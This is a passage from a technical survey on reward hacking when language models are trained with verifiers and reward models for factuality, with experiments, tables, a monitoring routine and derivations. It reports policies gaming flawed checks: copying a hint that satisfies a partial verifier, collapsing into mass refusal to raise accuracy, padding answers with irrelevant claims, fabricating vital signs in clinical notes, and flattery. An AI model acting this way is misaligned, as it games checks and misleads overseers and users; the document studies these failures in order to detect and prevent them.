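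In a test of the method, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint that had those two right and the others wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and labels for every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. With labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were still correct.

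Partial auditing worked well here probably because all the errors came from one trick. False acceptances on factual questions vary more, so a quarter of the labels may miss many of them. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces. The same labels could be used more simply, by adding the audited mistakes to the verifier's instructions or correcting the references that caused them before continuing training.

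### Vague answers and refusals

Even if every false acceptance were corrected, a policy could still write less. Amatya and colleagues compared factuality methods and showed how different rewards affect how much a model says. They used the same prompts, judges and claim-checking procedure for all five trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Two of the methods, FLAME and KnowRL, appeared earlier. A third, which they call FactGRPO, uses the weighted sum from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. FactAlign trains on labels that mark whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, puts that estimate in the prompt, and bases part of the reward on it.

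The table gives results for about 490 biographies, with claims checked by web search, and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Training method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Share supported | Share supported and relevant | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
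| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest share of supported claims because its answers contain very few claims. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. The shortening happened during the initial fine-tuning on short answers, before reinforcement learning, so the reward didn't cause it. But a developer who tracked only the share of supported claims would have ranked FAITH best in the table.

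KnowRL shows how a reward for refusing can produce a misleading gain in accuracy. Amatya and colleagues tested the released version on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 10% to 93% and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Four of five training runs of KnowRL in its original setup ended with the policy refusing at least 96% of questions. In the fifth, which used a lower learning rate and began with fine-tuning on examples, the policy refused 0.2%. All five runs gave refusals the same reward, so a developer can't predict from that reward alone whether a policy will collapse into refusing.

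Fewer refusals aren't always an improvement. In the common comparison, FactGRPO cut refusals on SimpleQA from 81% to 41%. Correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, but wrong ones rose from 15% to 53%. Most of this change came from the fine-tuning stage.

A score that combines accuracy with the amount of correct information makes these cases easier to see. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use

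$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),$$

where $P$ is the share of claims with support, $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the number expected in a good answer. If $K$ is 20, an answer with two claims, both supported, scores 0.18. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 24 scores 0.55. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain when unsure lowered its average on five sets of long-form questions from 65.6 to 30.2 on a 100-point scale.

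The results from Luo and colleagues also qualify the finding by Amatya and colleagues that factuality training did little for Llama 3.1 8B. Luo and colleagues first fine-tuned that model to reason, then trained it with either a VeriScore reward or Binary RAR. Its combined score rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. The same rewards changed the scores of three Qwen3 models by less than two points. The FactGRPO run in the common comparison received only a tenth of the published training, so longer training may explain some of the difference.

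### True but irrelevant padding

True statements that do not answer the question still count towards the $F_1$ score. Amatya and colleagues call these filler claims and found them in about two-fifths of the long answers from every method whose models wrote at length. One prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. A model trained with FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three others. The factuality part of its reward was 0.93, out of a maximum just below 1. That run did not include the preference term, which could have penalised the digression, though it adds at most 0.1 in the full reward.

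A contradiction test would accept this answer too, since nothing in it conflicts with a reference about Suarez.

FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of filler claims, but it is less clear that training taught the policy to add them. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims in biographies by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 for the trained one. On general factual instructions, the share fell by 12.7 points for the untrained model and 15.3 for the trained one. The untrained model already wrote a lot of filler, and this short training run did not consistently change how much.

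Stronger evidence comes from a task where a program can calculate the true score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and the researchers can compute exactly which ones determined the decision. The true score rises when an explanation cites those features and falls when it cites others. One of the faulty verifiers checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize unnecessary ones.

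By the end of training with this verifier, the verifier's score on held-out cases was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871 on average. The number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. The explanations in those runs shortened from 65 words to 57 and from 68 to 58, so a developer who tracked only length would have missed the padding with extra features.

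When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and several model settings, the true score ended below that of the matching exact-reward run in all ten cases, and clearly below it in seven. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size, and it covers only this kind of explanation.

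Arunkumar and colleagues recommend penalising unnecessary content and, if some verifier bias is unavoidable, choosing a verifier that underrates answers. A contradiction test tends to overrate them because it gives full marks to unsupported claims. However, unlike the sufficiency check, it doesn't reward the policy for adding such claims. In a restricted comparison, the incentive to add them comes from the reward model, so the developer should check whether its scores rise when irrelevant facts are added to an accepted answer. Making the verifier stricter would reduce padding only by rejecting more good answers.

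The rubric experiments show the same incentive with a good verifier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but conciseness fell from 5.7 to 2.8 and factual correctness from 4.9 to 4.0.

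### False details on which the reference is silent

As factual correctness fell, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training. Answers that met more of the criteria for included content also contained more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many criteria they met. Factual correctness may have fallen simply because longer answers contained more claims that could be false.

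The factual check can reject an answer for an added claim only if the reference covers that claim. Suppose that one claim in ten is false and the reference covers 40% of claims, whether true or false. Then 6% of claims are both false and unchecked. An answer with five claims has a 27% chance of containing at least one such claim, and an answer with 15 has a 60% chance. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, training can increase the number of unchecked false claims per answer even if the policy's accuracy per claim doesn't fall.

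The figure of 40% is realistic for biographies. Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims by web search and against the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported only about 40% of the claims that web search supported. It probably didn't mention most of the others, and a contradiction test against the article would also let through false claims on those points.

A second verifier can't find these errors if it uses the same reference. It needs other evidence, such as web search results, or people have to check the claims. The developer can record how many claims in each accepted answer the reference neither supports nor contradicts. If that number rises during training, the check is covering less of what the policy writes.

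Web search can reduce human checking. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. People can therefore mainly check neutral claims that a search fails to support, along with a small sample of the others. When they find a false detail that several answers share, the developer should add the correct fact to the reference, as with the length of Amundsen's march.

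### A monitoring routine

A developer can run the first test before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality, including padded and wrong ones, and measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two higher. The sufficiency check did so 21% of the time and a language-model judge 9%, and training with the judge did no measurable harm. For factual questions, the developer can write a good answer, a padded version, a vague version and one with a false detail, then compare their total rewards, including the reward model's contribution.

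The developer needs a fixed set of about 300 prompts that the policy never trains on. The policy answers all of them every 25 to 50 updates during training.

1. **Second verifier.** A model from a different family judges the answers, preferably with evidence from web search as well as the reference. The developer tracks how many answers each verifier accepts. Among prompts whose answer has changed from rejected to accepted, the developer also records how often the second verifier disagrees. This adapts the measure in the last column of the rubric table.
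2. **Human audit.** People label the 50 accepted answers with the highest reward-model scores and another 50 chosen at random. They mark whether each answer is correct, relevant and specific, without seeing the scores. The high-scoring answers show what training is reinforcing most. The random ones estimate how common each failure is, and have a 92% chance of including at least one case of a failure that affects 5% of accepted answers.
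3. **Counts.** The developer records length, refusals, supported claims, relevant claims and neutral claims per answer. Refusals need their own line because they can raise acceptance while lowering the number of correct answers.
4. **Comparison with the best checkpoint.** If any of these measures worsens, people label the current answers to all 300 prompts and compare them with the labels for the best earlier checkpoint.

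Disagreement between verifiers is a reason to read the answers, but it does not prove that the training verifier is wrong. Amatya and colleagues scored each trained model's answers with all five methods' rewards and found that the rewards often conflicted. FLAME's reward scored the FLAME-trained model lower than the untrained one, while KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards scored the FLAME-trained model higher. FactGRPO's reward gave its own model much higher scores, but only because every other model's answers failed its format check. Two verifiers can similarly disagree over format or length when the facts are the same.

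For the stopping rule, let $L$ be the number of prompts where a good answer has become a bad one, and $W$ the number where a bad answer has become a good one. Training should stop if

$$L - W > 2\sqrt{L+W}.$$

With 34 losses and 16 gains, the difference of 18 exceeds the threshold of about 14, so training stops. Comparing answers to the same prompts makes the test more sensitive than comparing two overall percentages. Repeated testing will occasionally stop a healthy run, so the developer can pause and label a second answer to each prompt before deciding. "Good" should mean correct, relevant and specific enough to be useful. A developer who prefers refusals to false answers can count a change from a false answer to a refusal as a gain.

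The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. In all four main rubric runs, it was highest at or near the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had already peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second verifier. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference in average log-probability per token shrinks as the policy learns to do without the rubric what it does with it.

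Under GPT-4o-mini, this difference stopped shrinking partway through training. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer could try the same calculation with the reference answer in the prompt, but the experiments used only rubrics. The policy might also copy a short reference, which would make the comparison less useful.

After stopping training, the developer should return to the best checkpoint and fix the cause before resuming. Running the fixed check on the stored answers shows whether it rejects the mistakes found in the audit and still accepts the answers that people marked as good.

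## Conditions under which the restricted reward can be trusted

Audits and monitoring can catch a failure once training has begun to cause it, but a short calculation shows beforehand what a restricted comparison guarantees and which mistakes by the verifier or the reward model would undermine that guarantee. The derivation below is new but builds on formulas from Dandapanthula and colleagues.

### A guarantee with two terms

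For a given prompt, let $h(y)$ be the true reward of answer $y$, the score it would get from a judge who made no mistakes. The value of a policy $\mu$ is its average true reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi$:

$$J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[h(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

The best policy is $\pi_h \propto \pi e^{\beta h}$. Suppose restricted training produces the policy $\pi_{r,S}$, which is proportional to $\pi e^{\beta r}$ on the accepted set $S$ and zero elsewhere. Suppose also that, after adding some constant to every score, $r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ for every accepted answer. Then

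$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_{r,S}) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_h(S),$$

where $\pi_h(S)$ is the share of the best policy's answers that the verifier would accept.

The first term limits the loss against $\pi_{h,S}$, the best policy that gives only accepted answers.

1. Adding a constant to every score leaves the trained policy unchanged, so we can assume that $r$ and $h$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on $S$.
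2. Let $J_r$ be the objective with $r$ in place of $h$. For a policy that gives only accepted answers, $J_r$ and $J$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because the penalty is the same in both.
3. Among those policies, $\pi_{r,S}$ has the highest $J_r$. This is the exact solution from the first section, applied to the starting model with the rejected answers removed.
4. Therefore $J(\pi_{r,S}) \ge J_r(\pi_{r,S}) - \varepsilon \ge J_r(\pi_{h,S}) - \varepsilon \ge J(\pi_{h,S}) - 2\varepsilon$.

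The second term is the exact cost of confining the policy to $S$.

1. Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi(y)e^{\beta h(y)}$ over all answers. Then $\ln(\pi_h/\pi) = \beta h - \ln Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the reward and leaves $J(\pi_h) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z$.
2. In the same way, $J(\pi_{h,S}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z_S$, where $Z_S$ sums over accepted answers only.
3. The ratio $Z_S/Z$ is $\pi_h(S)$, so the difference between the two values is $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi_h(S)$.

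When $\beta\varepsilon$ is below 4, the first term has a tighter bound. A step in the proof by Dandapanthula and colleagues expresses this kind of loss in terms of the variance of $h - r$. If $h - r$ stays within an interval of length $2\varepsilon$, its variance is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the loss is at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$.

### Which verifier error affects which term

A false acceptance adds to $S$ an answer that the reward model may badly overrate, which increases $\varepsilon$. A false rejection removes an answer that the best policy would often give, which lowers $\pi_h(S)$ and increases the loss from confining the policy to $S$.

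Suppose the true rewards of the South Pole answers are 1.2 for A, 1.8 for B, −2 for C, 0.2 for D and 0 for E. The starting model gives each answer a probability of 20%, and $\beta = 1$.

| Reference | Accepted | Limit on first term ($2\varepsilon$) | Actual loss within $S$ | Cost of confinement | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All five | 4.8 | 1.46 | 0 | 1.46 |
| One line | A, B, D, E | 2.4 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
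| Fuller | A, B, D | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The reward model overrates E by 2.2 points, so rejecting E removes most of the remaining loss. Rejecting E also slightly lowers the best achievable objective value, because the objective penalises moving away from the starting model, and even the best policy would give E about 9% of the time. If the verifier wrongly rejected B as well, this reduction would grow to 0.95. At very high optimisation pressure, the reduction approaches the gap in true reward between the best answer and the best accepted one, which would be 0.6 here.

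The guarantee also assumes that training eliminates rejected answers, but a hard gate only gives them a low reward. With the gate used earlier ($\alpha = 0.6$), the exact solution would still produce C or E 24% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 3% at $\beta = 4$.

The developer can estimate typical errors in $r$ from the earlier test on pairs of correct answers. If the reward model scores two answers equally but 60% of labellers prefer one of them, the error in the score gap is about 0.4 under the Bradley–Terry formula. However, $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst accepted answer, and a typical sample may not contain it.

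### One wrong answer in a hundred

Suppose 1% of the probability in the accepted set is on wrong answers. Correct answers have a true reward of 0 and score 0, while wrong answers have a true reward of −1 but score 2. The average error over accepted answers is only 0.03 points, but $2\varepsilon$ is 3. Training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by $e^{2\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Wrong answers after training | Loss |
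|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.87 |

Best-of-N produces the same kind of magnification. A starting share of 1% is optimistic. On the ordinary prompt used earlier, 6.6% of accepted answers were wrong, and the same overrating would raise that share to 34% at $\beta = 1$.

Wrong answers would have to make up less than about 0.0025% of the accepted set before training to stay below 1% after training at $\beta = 3$. By the $3/n$ rule, the developer would have to check about 120,000 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no errors to show this. The developer can instead lower $\beta$, reduce the overrating, or look for errors among the kinds of answers that training is likely to make more common.

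### Length, flattery and style

When the verifier accepts two answers, the gap between their reward-model scores changes their relative odds in training exactly as it would without the restriction. Suppose the reward model adds half a point when B opens by praising the user's question. The praise does not contradict the reference, so the verifier accepts both versions, and training multiplies the odds of the flattering version over the plain one by 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 at $\beta = 4$.

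Reward models have many preferences of this kind. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five style biases, including a tendency to score long answers highly regardless of how helpful they are. One benchmark used in *BiasReducer* (2026) separates seven superficial qualities: length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that state-of-the-art reward models still show sycophancy and overconfidence.

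The same paper reports that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models. It warns that a policy may get inflated scores from a reward model that favours the style of the policy's base model. The RewardBench 2 experiments gave a reason to choose a reward model from the policy's own family, but a developer who does this should check for inflated scores.

The factual check catches some sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. If a user suggests that Scott was first, an answer that agrees contradicts the reference and fails. Agreeing with a user that the march took thirty days would pass, because the one-line reference doesn't say how long it took, and empty praise would pass with any reference.

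The verifier will also accept an answer with unjustified confidence if its claim happens to be true or the reference doesn't cover it. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality, which encourages policies to replace hedged answers with confident ones whether or not they are certain.

Removing every effect of length would also be a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, and cites evidence that the link flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. The paper mainly argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation pressure towards others, so a developer who corrects for length should then test again for flattery and overconfidence. One way is to change only the tone, layout or opening line of accepted answers and record how much the score moves. Those shifts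 in score directly measure errors that contribute to $\varepsilon$.

Whether the restricted reward can be trusted also depends on what the check leaves out. In the test that Arunkumar and colleagues ran before training, a verifier that checked only the final decision ranked the worse explanation higher 50.4% of the time. One that rewarded naming the right reasons, with no penalty for extra ones, did so 13.2% of the time. A matching rule that compares only names and dates also ignores the reasons, so the reward model has to judge those and everything else in the answer.

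### Envelope sampling

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, a method that collects human labels for the answers that training might make common and uses those labels to correct the proxy before the main run.

1. The developer trains a trial copy of the policy against the uncorrected judge.
2. The trial copy writes outputs. A program keeps some at random, with a higher chance of keeping outputs that the trial copy was unlikely to write.
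3. Experts label the outputs that the program kept.
4. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its instructions.
5. The developer trains the original policy against the corrected judge.

The sampling rule comes from a bound on the loss. If $\rho$ is the distribution from which the labelled outputs come and $r$ is the corrected reward, then

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,C(\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r).$$

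The variance measures how much error remains on outputs like those experts labelled. The coverage factor $C(\rho)$ is the largest factor by which any policy between $\pi_r$ and $\pi_h$ makes an output more common than it is in $\rho$. In the 1% example at $\beta = 3$, labelling outputs from the starting model gives a factor of about 80, because training raises the wrong answers from 1% to 80%. Unlike the $2\varepsilon$ guarantee, this bound doesn't require a small error on every output, but it is looser when coverage is poor.

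Nobody knows $h$ in advance, so the method considers every reward within a certain distance of the judge. For each output, it finds the highest probability that training against any of these rewards could give that output, then samples outputs in proportion to these probabilities. Sampling this way minimises the worst-case coverage factor. The guarantee depends on the true reward and the corrected reward both being within that distance of the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this.

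The paper also analyses a simple model with one good output and $K$ bad ones. The starting model rarely produces a bad output, but the judge overrates all the bad ones, and each label corrects the score of only one output. If there are 100 bad outputs with a combined probability of 1%, finding them all takes an average of about 52,000 draws from the starting model, but at most about 1,050 from the envelope when optimisation pressure is high enough. The paper proves that every sampling distribution needs at least on the order of $K \log K$ labels, which the envelope achieves.

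#### Invented vital signs and false beliefs

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and Qwen3-8B judged the notes for completeness. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, even invented ones. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note invented a blood pressure of 120/80 and readings for four other vital signs, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18.

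GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes in place of expert reviewers, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The researchers then trained the note-writer with 128 DPO updates and repeated the process three times.

| | Before training | Labels from starting model | Labels from envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
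| Quality (0–1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Original judge's completeness score (0–1) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

Both corrected judges improved completeness, but only the one corrected with envelope labels prevented the rise in fabrication. Envelope labels led to instructions that gave zero credit for any invented set of numerical vital signs, whereas labels from the starting model led to milder penalties. A single run with older models showed the same pattern, with a severe fabrication rate of 17.4% using labels from the starting model and 0.2% using envelope labels. All these labels came from language models, so the experiments show that the method can align one model's scores with another's, but they don't establish clinical accuracy.

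The second experiment used the trivia questions from the first section, where the biased judge raised the error from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the starting model, the error was still 33.5%, compared with 2.1% after 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope. There were only 116 different answers to label, and finding them all took 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the starting model. Each question had two possible answers, so a label corrected the judge's error completely, which rarely happens with open-ended text.

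Labelling ordinary samples from the trial copy, without favouring rare ones, is simpler than the envelope and often works as well. In the clinical task, after 64 updates, this method produced one severe fabrication in 192 notes, compared with four for the envelope and 29 for the starting model. The envelope had a clear advantage in simulations where the judge overrated some bad outputs much more than others. The trial copy then produced mainly the most overrated output, so labels on its samples missed the other bad outputs. A developer could therefore start by labelling the trial copy's ordinary outputs and add rarer ones if the labels keep showing the same mistake.

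#### Compared with a reference-based check

| | Reference-based check | Envelope sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A reference answer for each training prompt | Expert labels on selected outputs |
| Models needed | A verifier with known error rates | A trial policy whose output probabilities are available |
| Main assumption | References are true and cover the important claims | The judge is already close to the truth, and corrections generalise |
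| Errors it can address | Contradictions of the reference | Any error the labellers recognise, including padding and flattery |

Envelope sampling suits tasks such as clinical notes, where the same kind of mistake appears in many outputs and one new instruction can correct it. Factual mistakes vary more, and telling a judge that a march took eight weeks doesn't help it with a question about chemistry. But a reference can be used to reject thousands of different false answers to its own prompt, even if nobody has seen them before.

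The developer can also combine the two methods by running a short trial with the restricted reward, then having people label the accepted answers that became more common. If those answers are false, the developer extends the reference or corrects the verifier. If they are true but padded or flattering, the developer corrects the reward model instead.

### When reward errors do little harm

The two-term guarantee describes the final result of ideal training, but the path towards it matters too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how errors affect that path. Their simplified policy gives each output a number called a logit, and a higher logit relative to the others means a higher probability. In the simplest case they consider, an output's logit changes at a rate of

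$$\pi(y)\,[r(y) - V],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability and $V$ is the policy's current average reward.

Training doesn't normally raise the probability of outputs that score below the average, and their exact scores matter little. Under a hard gate, every rejected answer scores below the average as long as the policy produces some accepted ones, so mistakes in how HERO orders rejected answers should do little harm. When the verifier rejects every answer in a group, the average falls within the range of rejected scores, and these mistakes can do more harm. Rejecting the best answer is harmful in either case.

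Errors on very rare outputs also have little effect if training is short. The paper guarantees this only when the outputs' starting probability is exponentially small in the training time. This is consistent with the 1% example, because an accepted error that is harmless in a short run can still take over in a long one.

More surprisingly, some errors in the reward help. Suppose a policy writes a precise answer 0.1% of the time, a vague but correct one 30% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. By the formula above, training initially raises the vague answer's logit about 260 times as fast as the precise answer's, so the precise answer can become rarer even while its logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time if the best output starts out rare enough. Wrongly giving the mediocre output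 the lowest reward lets the policy move directly to the best one.

A false rejection of D could therefore speed up training, even though it counts as a loss in the two-term guarantee. This is another reason to require key facts when the policy often gives vague answers but sometimes gives precise ones. If it never gives precise ones, rejecting the vague ones leaves it nothing to learn from. The danger is also smaller when the mediocre and best outputs are similar, because training on one can then help the policy produce the other. This probably applies to A and B because they share a name and date.

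The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact updates, but an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B gave results consistent with them. Each answer had to satisfy two formatting instructions. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both led it to learn both. In some cases, however, half credit worked and rewarding only full success failed, so the starting success rates are not enough to choose between the two rewards.

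Shang and colleagues also tried to use these ideas to build a better test of reward models. Their test doesn't count ranking mistakes when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model as the true reward. The new test usually predicted the results better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer who has measured a reward model's accuracy on accepted answers still needs a trial run to see how well the model trains the policy.

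### Assuming that the proxy and the truth are correlated

Another approach assumes that the proxy is related to the true reward on average and trains for the worst case consistent with that. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a correlation $\kappa$ between the two rewards over the starting policy's behaviour. If both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there, the true reward of a new policy $\mu$ satisfies

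$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[h] \ge \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[r] - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\mu[r]^2}.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, and it grows quickly when a rare output becomes common. Training maximises the right-hand side, so a higher proxy reward helps only if it outweighs this penalty. The bound doesn't apply to a policy that produces outputs the starting policy never produces, because the correlation doesn't cover them.

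A reward model's scores can correlate highly with the true reward even if the model makes rare, serious errors. In a variation on the 1% example, half of the correct answers have a true reward of 1 and half −1, and the reward model gives each its true reward as a score. The wrong 1% still have a true reward of −1 and a score of 2. The correlation is 0.96, but ordinary training at $\beta = 3$ makes 29% of answers wrong. The formula accounts for these errors. Its first term is 1.19, but the penalty reduces the guaranteed improvement to 0.43, mostly because wrong answers have become so much more common.

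Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a small grid world and RLHF. It did better than earlier methods in the worst case, which is what it optimises, and remained competitive on the true reward. In the RLHF test, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model served as the true reward. They didn't know the right value of $\kappa$ in advance, so they tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for RLHF and 0.9 for glucose monitoring.

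To apply the bound to a restricted comparison, a developer would need the correlation among accepted answers only. Like the AUROC in the HERO experiments, a correlation over all answers may mainly reflect how well the reward model separates true answers from false ones. The developer could estimate $\kappa$ from a few hundred human-rated accepted answers, but that sample would contain only a handful of the rare errors in the 1% example.
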